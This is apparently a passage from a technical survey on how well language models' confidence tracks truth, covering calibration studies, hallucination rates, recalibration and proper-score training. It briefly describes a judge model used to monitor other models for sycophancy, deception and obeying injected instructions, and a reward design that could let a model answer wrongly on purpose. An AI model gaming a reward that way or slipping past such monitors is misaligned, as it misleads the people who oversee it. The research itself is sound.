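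The researchers measured a model's confidence by how often it gave the same answer. They asked it each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7.

Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every experiment. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base model and a version trained to imitate sample answers were better calibrated than a third version, trained first on sample answers and then on preferences between answers.

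Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss, a form of log loss and so a proper score, by making every wording of those answers slightly less probable. A long training run should find such a simple improvement. Training that rewards preferred answers has no such effect. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. Their claim that training finds these improvements rests on weaker theoretical results and on the experiments.

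To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict its answer fairly well before it produces the first word. That is realistic when the question is what the capital of France is, but not when the problem takes a page of working. On the mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but far fewer than 50 samples gave that answer.

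Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, which has harder problems. If a truth estimator works by letting a chat model reason many times and counting the votes, the count can therefore be too low or too high, and a user with a new problem doesn't know which.

These results cover only the calibration of a model's confidence in its most common answer. They are encouraging for pretrained models, but most people use instruct models.

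### What stated confidence predicts

Many companies that sell access to a chat model don't expose its token probabilities, so the only confidence figure available is the one the model writes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether that figure estimates the chance that the model's answer is right.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled steps or as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer's token, rescaled using separate questions. In the second, the model was shown its own answer and decided whether to release it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The model was not told about this decision before it rated its confidence.

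In the main test, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered graduate-level questions from MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, without reasoning first. Their accuracy ranged from 29% to 65%. Kumaran calculated the correctness AUC of each confidence measure, and a second AUC for how well the measure separated released answers from withheld ones. The last column below is the second AUC minus the first.

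| Confidence measure | Correctness AUC | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Ten labelled steps | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Stated confidence was therefore a weak predictor of whether an answer was right, and a better predictor of whether the model would keep it. Estienne and colleagues' objection to correctness AUC doesn't apply to this comparison, because all three measures describe the same answers from the same model. Token probabilities also accounted for most of what the three measures together could predict about correctness. The median share that only stated confidence could predict was 2%.

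Kumaran points out that the differences in the table could arise even if a model's confidence contains nothing but an estimate of correctness. If the model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some cut-off, that confidence will predict very well whether the model answers. Kumaran therefore removed everything in the stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. It still predicted whether the model answered, but it was close to useless for predicting correctness.

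Measurements inside the Gemma models are consistent with this. The models' internal state just after answering indicated whether they would later withhold the answer. In Gemma 4, changing that state along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. Kumaran found the same gap between commitment and correctness in four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

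Each model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both question sets, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so its decisions to withhold gave some information about which answers were wrong. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that an announced penalty hardly changes whether a model answers, because a model's decisions can follow its confidence closely even if its cut-off for answering doesn't change with the penalty.

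All of this is evidence about discrimination, so the table doesn't show whether a stated 90% is too high. Stated confidence can also carry little information. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 gave 100 as its confidence more than 98% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

### Predictions about science

A truth estimator for research has to judge claims whose truth nobody knows yet. *SciPredict* approximates this with 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions come from papers published after March 2025, which is later than the training cutoffs of the models tested. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements, and the model has to predict the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short text.

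The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The researchers asked the models and the experts to rate their confidence and each question's *feasibility*, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their confidence or feasibility ratings. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated infeasible to about 80% on those they rated feasible.

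So the experts were no more accurate than the models, but far more useful. If they had sorted the questions into just those two groups, an overall accuracy of 20% would mean that about one question in five was in the feasible group. Someone who acted only on the answers to those questions would be right four times out of five. No threshold would help with the models, because their epistemic correctness curve would be flat at about 20%.

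*SciPredict* describes the experts as strongly calibrated. Strictly, their feasibility ratings show discrimination rather than calibration, since a rating on a scale isn't a probability that could match a frequency. The models' ratings showed neither discrimination nor calibration.

The models also had trouble judging what they would need to know. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background facts, accuracy often fell. Combining the two sets of facts gave worse results in most cases than using the experts' facts alone.

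Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, came closer to testing a truth estimator. They gave a model a hypothesis from biology, such as the claim that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model then read the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and they hid that experiment from the model. Half of the hypotheses were true, and they came from three fields, with 2,000 test cases in each.

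Claude Opus 5 had a truth AUC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.737, so both ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that an estimator gives 0.15 to half of the hypotheses and 0.45 to the other half, and that 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are true. Its truth AUC is 0.70. Its resolution is 0.04 and its reliability term is 0.0425, so miscalibration adds slightly more to the Brier score than resolution subtracts, and the score is 0.2525. Both estimates are below 0.5, so every verdict is False and accuracy is 50%.

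The real models also gave probabilities that were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but a model with this error can be overconfident in its verdicts. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.15 to hypotheses that are true 30% of the time, it is 85% confident when it judges them false but right only 70% of the time.

Part of the problem may be the test. The databases behind it are unbalanced, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be true. If most claims of this kind are false, starting from a low probability is reasonable in biology but wrong for this benchmark. When the researchers told the models to start from 0.5, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse, so an incorrect starting point doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

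They also measured how far each new result moved a model. If a result makes a model multiply its odds on a hypothesis by ten, the actual odds should be ten times as high as in similar cases where a result left the model's odds unchanged. The models generally updated more than the outcomes justified, and the order of the results also affected their answers. In the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. The untrained models gave too much weight to summaries covering the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on a single gene.

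### Jev on 44 benchmarks

TypeSafe's Jev, unlike the chat models, was built to return probabilities. *Just Ask Jev*, published in September 2026, tested how well it detects bad behaviour in other AI models. The researchers collected 44 existing benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hallucination and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They ran five small open models on these benchmarks, which produced 7,193 cases. They used each benchmark's own scoring method, usually a fixed rule or a language model acting as judge, to determine whether a failure had occurred.

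Jev received the input and output of the model under test and answered a question such as whether the response showed sycophancy. Its probability of "yes" is the probability that the corresponding statement is true, so the results below cover truth AUC and the calibration of p. Six benchmarks had fewer than five cases of the rarer class, too few to score. Of the 38 that remained, 31 suited a plain yes-or-no question.

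Jev's median truth AUC on those 31 benchmarks was 0.886 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.95). To check that this wasn't easy to achieve, the researchers built two simple detectors, one that used only the length of the response and one that learned from labelled cases which words go with failure. Jev had no labelled cases to learn from, but it beat the better of the two on 25 of the 31 benchmarks.

Tailoring the question's wording to each benchmark made little difference. The researchers wrote many questions for each benchmark, chose the one that did best on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. This raised the AUC by about 0.006, which was indistinguishable from zero. Keeping the probabilities instead of only the top answer mattered much more. On 28 of 30 benchmarks, the AUC was lower when the researchers used only Jev's top choice among "yes", "no" and "undetermined" than when they used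 its probability from the plain question.

The median AUC was 0.872 on eight benchmarks with validated labels and 0.949 on 20 benchmarks without them. Labels count as validated if they follow from a known right answer or if somebody has checked the scoring against human judgment. Language models produced most of the unvalidated labels, so part of the higher figure may come from the evaluated model and the labeling model making the same judgments, whether or not those judgments are right.

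Jev agreed with human annotators about as well as the benchmark's own judge, GPT-4o mini, did. On 1,360 labelled responses to harmful requests, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.809 for Jev and 0.811 for GPT-4o mini. Where the two models disagreed, the annotators agreed with Jev 49% of the time. On the responses written by GPT-3.5, however, Jev's kappa was 0.668 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.790.

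### Jev's errors about base rates

Jev's pooled ECE is 0.047, but its median ECE on single benchmarks is 0.168. Small test sets explain only part of this gap, since a perfectly calibrated model would have a median of 0.074 on sets this small. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was higher than 95% of simulated values for a calibrated model. Six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels also had an ECE above the level expected by chance, so bad labels aren't the main cause.

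The researchers attribute the miscalibration to a mismatch of base rates. On a typical benchmark, Jev's average predicted probability of failure differed from the actual failure rate by 0.125. ECE can't be smaller than that difference, because the gaps in the separate bins have to add up to it, so this error accounts for a large part of the 0.168. Jev was good at judging which cases in a set were more likely to be failures, but much worse at judging how common failures were in that set. In the pooled figure, errors in opposite directions offset each other, as with the chemistry and history statements earlier.

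Jev probably could not have inferred the base rates. They depend on which model produced the responses, how the benchmark's builders chose the prompts and how strict the scoring was, and a single response contains little evidence of any of these. But a user of Jev is in the same position as the testers. Someone who monitors one chatbot for one kind of failure has one base rate, so 0.168 is the relevant figure for them.

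The researchers tried an algorithm that estimates the base rate of a set from the scores alone and shifts the probabilities to match. They measured the resulting verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Median F1 fell from 0.706 with the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the version of the method. So the probabilities alone weren't enough to determine how far off they were.

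Choosing the cut-off with ten labelled cases from a benchmark raised median F1 to 0.793, and using more labels raised it to 0.822. Most of the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, especially four with rule-based scoring where Jev ranked the cases well but gave nearly all of them low probabilities. On validated labels, the ordinary cut-off was already as good, and choosing a new one with ten cases made F1 slightly worse. The researchers still recommend using ten labelled cases in general. That seems sensible for reproducing a particular scoring rule, but less clearly so for finding out whether a failure occurred.

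Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Its median accuracy was 0.793 over all cases (coincidentally the same as the F1 above) and 0.933 on the half of the decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5. On a benchmark with exactly these two accuracies, the other half of the decisions would be right only 65% of the time. An operator could accept the confident half and send the rest to a person or a more expensive model.

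This result was measured at 50% coverage, not at a fixed threshold. Jev's probabilities are higher on some benchmarks than on others, so the most confident half of its decisions might start at 0.9 on one benchmark and at 0.7 on another. At the median, one accepted decision in 15 is wrong, which may be fine for sorting a queue of cases but is far too many for a guardrail that acts without review.

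### Faulty labels among Jev's apparent errors

The researchers examined Jev's apparent confident errors, where it gave a probability near 0 or 1 and the label was the opposite. In three benchmarks, they found that the labels were at fault.

One part of SycophancyEval is supposed to detect whether a model changes its answer to please the user, but its label records only whether the answer was wrong. The researchers showed this by giving Jev the true answer, which raised its AUC from 0.540 to 0.941. They then made a new label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion. On that label, giving Jev the true answer lowered its AUC from 0.712 to 0.288, so it ranked the cases backwards. A tester using only the official label would have concluded that the extra information had made Jev an excellent detector of sycophancy.

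Open-Prompt-Injection has a similar fault. It is meant to test whether a model obeys an instruction planted in its input, but its label depends on whether the model did the planted task accurately. A model that obeys but does the task badly can therefore count as having resisted. In another part of SycophancyEval, the language model that judged the responses applied the "no criticism" criterion inconsistently.

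Four more benchmarks, all based on the text adventure games of MACHIAVELLI, have labels that no estimator could reliably predict. A model chooses between two options in a scene, and the label records the consequences that annotators assigned to the chosen option. The scene doesn't reveal those consequences. When Jev is highly confident about these labels, it is still making a mistake, because the evidence doesn't justify that confidence.

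Jev was wrong in 25% of the other disagreements that the researchers classified, so treating the labels as correct would have overstated its errors in those cases about fourfold. Some labels are also unsettled in AbstentionBench, where two language models judged the same responses using the official instructions and their agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.05).

The study covers one version of Jev, in English, on responses from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may fail in ways that are harder to spot.

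### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public figures for the calibration of leading models come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a leaderboard of results on 2,500 very difficult questions. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence, and an older OpenAI model, o3-mini, grades the answer. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

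In August 2025, the calibration errors of the 33 listed models ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. The most accurate model got 25% right and had an error of 50 points. The next two got 22% and 20% right, but their errors were 72 and 34 points. So accuracy was a poor guide to calibration here too, although every model was poorly calibrated.

A later model could have a lower calibration error just because it answers more questions correctly. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90 when it gets 5% of the questions right and 36 when it gets 59% right, but in both cases its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the exam has risen to nearly 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives 53% for Opus 5.

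Scale AI's figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the experiments on stated confidence and on biological hypotheses also used earlier models. So none of these tests provides a calibration error, a truth AUC or a rate of confident errors at a stated threshold for the three newest families.

### Wrong answers from the newest models

Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have results on a simpler measure, how often they answer wrongly when they could have declined. The results come from AA-Omniscience, the test of difficult factual questions that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, so each wrong answer is a confident error by the model's own unstated threshold.

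Scores on this test have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Fable 5.1 43 on Jackson and colleagues' index. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.2 still reached 67 on the revised test, v1.1. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the scores, because the average score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published and secret questions.

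The company also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. Here are the figures for three successive versions of Fable. The shares of wrong answers and the last hallucination rate are calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
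|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more often. Artificial Analysis notes that these effects cancelled out, leaving both models with a net score of 43.4. They tie only because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score −133 for Fable 5 and −147 for Fable 5.1.

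Opus 5 changed in a similar way, according to The Decoder. Its index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but it answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low, hardly ever declined to answer factual questions when it didn't know the answer, so a model can be too doubtful on one task and too willing to answer on another.

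On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they answer at most 4% of all questions wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, either Gemini model would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right, while Fable 5.2 would score below zero. One of the Gemini models could be the better choice for a user who can't check the answers, even though Fable 5.2 leads the ranking.

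The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which can achieve such a rate by declining nearly everything.

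## What recalibration and training change

A developer whose model makes too many confident errors can adjust its probabilities after training or train the model differently. Papers on both approaches tend to describe them as improving calibration, but a user also needs to know how they affect accuracy, discrimination, and coverage at a low error rate. Most methods change only one or two of these.

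### Three ways to adjust probabilities

Post-hoc recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adjusts each probability it outputs with a fixed function, or map, that the developer fits on labelled statements. Two of the standard maps work on log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

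*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T:

σ(logit(p)/T).

If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91.

*Platt scaling* has a slope and a shift:

σ(a · logit(p) + b).

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with no shift. Without a shift, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a model that leans towards True or False.

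*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels, without using a formula. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calls the procedure pooling adjacent violators. The developer sorts the statements by probability and starts with each label, 1 or 0, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never fall. Isotonic regression can fit almost any pattern, but it gives all statements on the same step the same probability.

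### What a map leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing map preserves the order of probabilities, including ties. Truth AUC depends only on that order, so it stays the same, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is if its slope is positive. Isotonic regression usually isn't, because it maps some different probabilities to the same value.

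Accuracy can still change if the map moves some estimates across 0.5. In an earlier example, an estimator gave 0.15 to half of a set of hypotheses, of which 30% were true, and 0.45 to the other half, of which 70% were true. Temperature scaling can't raise 0.45 above 0.5, but Platt scaling with a = 1.10 and b = 1.07 turns 0.15 into 0.30 and 0.45 into 0.70. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and the Brier score falls from 0.2525 to 0.21, while truth AUC stays at 0.70. Correctness AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50 because every verdict now has the same confidence. It drops even though accuracy and the Brier score improve, which is another reason not to rank models by it.

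Temperature scaling doesn't change correctness AUC either when there are only two possible answers, since it shrinks the log-odds of True and False verdicts in the same proportion. With more than two, AUC can change, because an answer's new confidence depends on the whole list of probabilities, and two answers that had equal confidence can end up with very different ones. On questions with at least 11 options, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports a median confidence of 0.999 before temperature scaling. Afterwards, the middle 80% of confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93.

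### Recalibrating model A

Four of the five statements that A rated above 0.5 are true, as is one of the five it rated below 0.5. The simplest way to recalibrate A is therefore to replace every probability above 0.5 with 0.8 and every probability below 0.5 with 0.2. The table compares this method with temperature scaling at T = 2.5, which changes 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.95 to 0.76.

| | A | A with T = 2.5 | A mapped to 0.8 and 0.2 | B |
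|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.187 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| Truth AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correctness AUC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Right answers at τ = 0.9 | 8 of 10 | no answers | no answers | 4 of 4 |

Both repairs improve the Brier score and leave accuracy at 80%. The two-value map lowers truth AUC because A had scored most of the true statements above the Great Wall myth, and the map gives them the same score as the myth. At τ = 0.9, A no longer answers any statements, including the two it had confidently gotten wrong, while B still answers four and gets them right. Recalibration matched A's confidence to its 80% accuracy but added no information about which answers are wrong.

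These figures overstate performance because the same ten statements were used for fitting and testing. Isotonic regression fitted on those statements shows how large the overstatement can be. It gives A's four highest-rated statements a probability of 1, the Moon statement 0, and the other five 0.2. A's Brier score falls to 0.08 and its accuracy rises to 90%, both better than B's. But a single myth causes the fitted map to jump from 0.2 to 1 between ratings of 0.95 and 0.96, and the first false statement that A rates at 0.96 or above will make its log loss infinite. A real test needs separate statements for fitting and scoring.

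### Low calibration error with little discrimination

Shen (2026) ran such a test in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, using eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and stated their confidence. Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions from each benchmark and scored them on the rest.

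Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, because confidence that starts above 0.5 stays above it. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030 by assigning roughly 25% confidence to every answer. The model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a correctness AUC of 0.516, where 0.5 is chance.

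Shen also looked for thresholds at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one, and none did when the limit was 10%. A strictly increasing map can't change this, because it leaves the same sets of accepted answers available. The small fitting sets partly explain the result. For example, Qwen2.5 14B had no qualifying threshold at the 10% limit on the science questions, even though it was right on 91.8% of them.

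*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) uses a more flexible map called Truth AnChoring. A small neural network takes one raw uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and returns the probability that the answer is right. The network is trained to minimise log loss plus a penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. The paper tests it with ten raw scores, five open models and three sets of factual questions.

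For Ministral 3 8B, one of the models, average ECE fell by 0.17, 0.27 and 0.22 on the three sets, while correctness AUC rose by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. A large fall in ECE was to be expected because many of the raw scores were never meant as probabilities. When the raw score already was a probability, the recalibration map sometimes raised ECE, as with P(True) on TriviaQA, where it went from 0.053 to 0.086.

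The gains in AUC are also less impressive than they seem. AUC didn't change for most of the scores that already ranked Ministral's answers well. Some of the largest gains came from scores that had ranked answers backwards. The AUC of one such score rose from 0.349 to 0.651, which is exactly what reversing the order would do. That gain is useful, but a developer could get it by negating the score. The researchers prove that a score with little information about correctness must have an AUC near 0.5, and they say that remapping can't recover information the score lacks. Feeding the network two different scores did improve discrimination noticeably, since the second one adds information.

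### Training with a proper score as the reward

Reinforcement learning usually gives a language model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains that if a model spreads its probability over several options, its expected reward is the probability it puts on the right one. This is largest when the model puts everything on its best guess, so the reward trains the model to answer correctly but also pushes its probabilities to extremes.

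Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward to include the model's stated confidence q, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²,

that is, correctness minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance r of being right, the expected reward works out as

r² − (r − q)².

The model gets the highest reward by reporting q = r. That reward is r², so better answers still get a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward function.

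Log loss is also a proper score, but it is risky when added to a reward for correct answers. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 0.65. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allow this trick but didn't show models using it. A truth estimator can't use it because it doesn't choose the statement it has to judge.

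The most detailed results come from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, the December 2025 study in which putting a confidence target into each question failed. The paper then has the model state its confidence and averages the threshold reward over all targets t from 0 to 1. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an Unknown 2t − 1, the average is 2qc − q², the same reward as above.

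They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. For comparison, they trained a copy on right-or-wrong rewards alone. They also tried the value network, a second network that estimates during training how likely each answer is to succeed. The calibration error in the table is calculated with smoothing instead of bins.

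| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | Correctness AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.518 |
| Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.161 |
| Value network | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, untrained for this | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

The Brier reward improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas a strictly increasing recalibration map could not have improved discrimination. Accuracy didn't fall, but the three-point difference on 100 problems is too small to count as a gain. The value network, a by-product of ordinary training, was better calibrated than the confidence the model had learned to state.

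The small model had a lower Brier score than GPT-5, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because each model judged its own answers. If each had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, the small model would have scored 0.239 and GPT-5 0.218. The small model improved on its baseline by about a third and GPT-5 by about a twentieth, so the small model's confidence estimates were much better at identifying its wrong answers. GPT-5 is now an old model, and nobody had trained it for this test.

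Training with a proper score doesn't always bring such gains. In three runs reported in *SanSi*, a Brier-type reward lowered ECE by only 0.006 to 0.029 compared with ordinary supervised training, with almost the same accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) rightly describes the reward as an incentive for calibration and not a guarantee.

In the May 2026 study *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a model's random outputs follow a requested distribution, so the study tests less about truth estimation than its title suggests. They trained 12 models on prompts asking for one random number from, say, a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. On distributions that weren't in the training data, the error in the models' samples fell by a median factor of two to four.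 The skill carried over to requests such as naming a random city, but arithmetic got worse in many models, and scores on TruthfulQA hardly moved. A model can therefore learn to produce a 70% chance on request, but this training doesn't address whether 70% is the right figure for a particular claim.

### Comparing a claim under two conditions

*Contrastive factual evidence* obtains a probability of truth without any labels or training. It starts from the string probabilities that the first section warned against, which depend on wording and length as well as truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, published in October, compute the probability of the same claim twice, once after text introducing a factual statement and once after text introducing a non-factual one. If q₁ and q₀ are the two probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

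p = σ(ln q₁ − ln q₀ + ln(π/(1 − π))),

where π is the base rate. A long or oddly worded claim is improbable under both conditions, so much of that effect cancels in the subtraction. In practice the researchers divide the log-probabilities by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of introductions, which makes p an approximation to the Bayesian answer.

The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages and models of up to 14 billion parameters. The contrast's average ECE was 0.115, its Brier score 0.241 and its truth AUC 0.689. P(True), rescaled so that True and False add up to 1, had an ECE of 0.206, a Brier score of 0.269 and an AUC of 0.694. The contrast improved calibration but barely changed discrimination. Its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

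The results by language are a good reason not to rely on ECE. Hindi had the lowest ECE (0.060) but also the lowest AUC (0.581), while English had the highest of both (0.158 and 0.778). The researchers think the low ECE for Hindi and Thai partly reflects probabilities compressed towards 0.5, and they don't count it as evidence of a stronger signal.

Improving discrimination required changing the model. Qwen 3.5 4B was trained so that its evidence for a Hindi statement matched the original model's evidence for the English translation. This required no Hindi truth labels. AUC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. The demonstration was small, covering two models and two languages, but the training did improve how well the model ranked true statements above false ones.

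### New subjects and new base rates

The ranking carries over best to a new subject. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained one model on records of which answers from eight language models were right. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). When at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, it also allowed 30 percentage points more of the answers to be accepted than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did.

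The researchers then tested the MMLU-trained model on trivia questions. Its AUC of 0.896 matched that of a model trained on the trivia questions, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained model. Refitting its probabilities on 5% of the trivia data lowered its ECE to 0.031. The refit did not change AUC, but it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4% by moving the probabilities of some answers across the 0.5 threshold.

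The mathematics-trained Qwen model shows a similar split. On SimpleQA, training raised its correctness AUC from 0.561 to 0.704 and cut its calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. The study takes this as proof that calibration is a skill independent of knowledge, and points out that the error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly. Reporting 6% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.055, much better than the model's 0.341. After training, the model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was still far too high overall.

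Recalibration maps transfer less well between subjects. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models state the probability that a given answer was right, in eight subjects from arithmetic to summarisation. They fitted maps in one subject and applied them in another, for a total of 448 transfers. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of these transfers and temperature scaling in 13%. Platt scaling probably did worse largely because its shift term builds in the old subject's base rate. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new subject made the score worse in only 9% of cases.

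Each of these tests had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer. The best method only lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, scored 0.232 before recalibration. Platt scaling fitted on another subject worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new subject improved it by the same amount.

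Truth AnChoring also helps less when a map is applied to a different question set. Srey and colleagues found that ECE still fell by 0.14 on average, but AUC barely changed. Thresholds also transfer poorly. Shen took thresholds that kept errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models tested exceeded that limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

A change in base rate alone is easier to correct for if the new rate is known. Suppose an estimator is calibrated on a set where half the statements are true, and it gives a statement a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of statements are true in use, but they are otherwise similar, the odds become 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44 and the probability 0.31. In contrastive factual evidence, the correction is made by changing π, the assumed base rate. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements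 from 10% to 90% but left π at 0.5, ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. With the right π, ECE fell to as little as 0.04. AUC was the same throughout.

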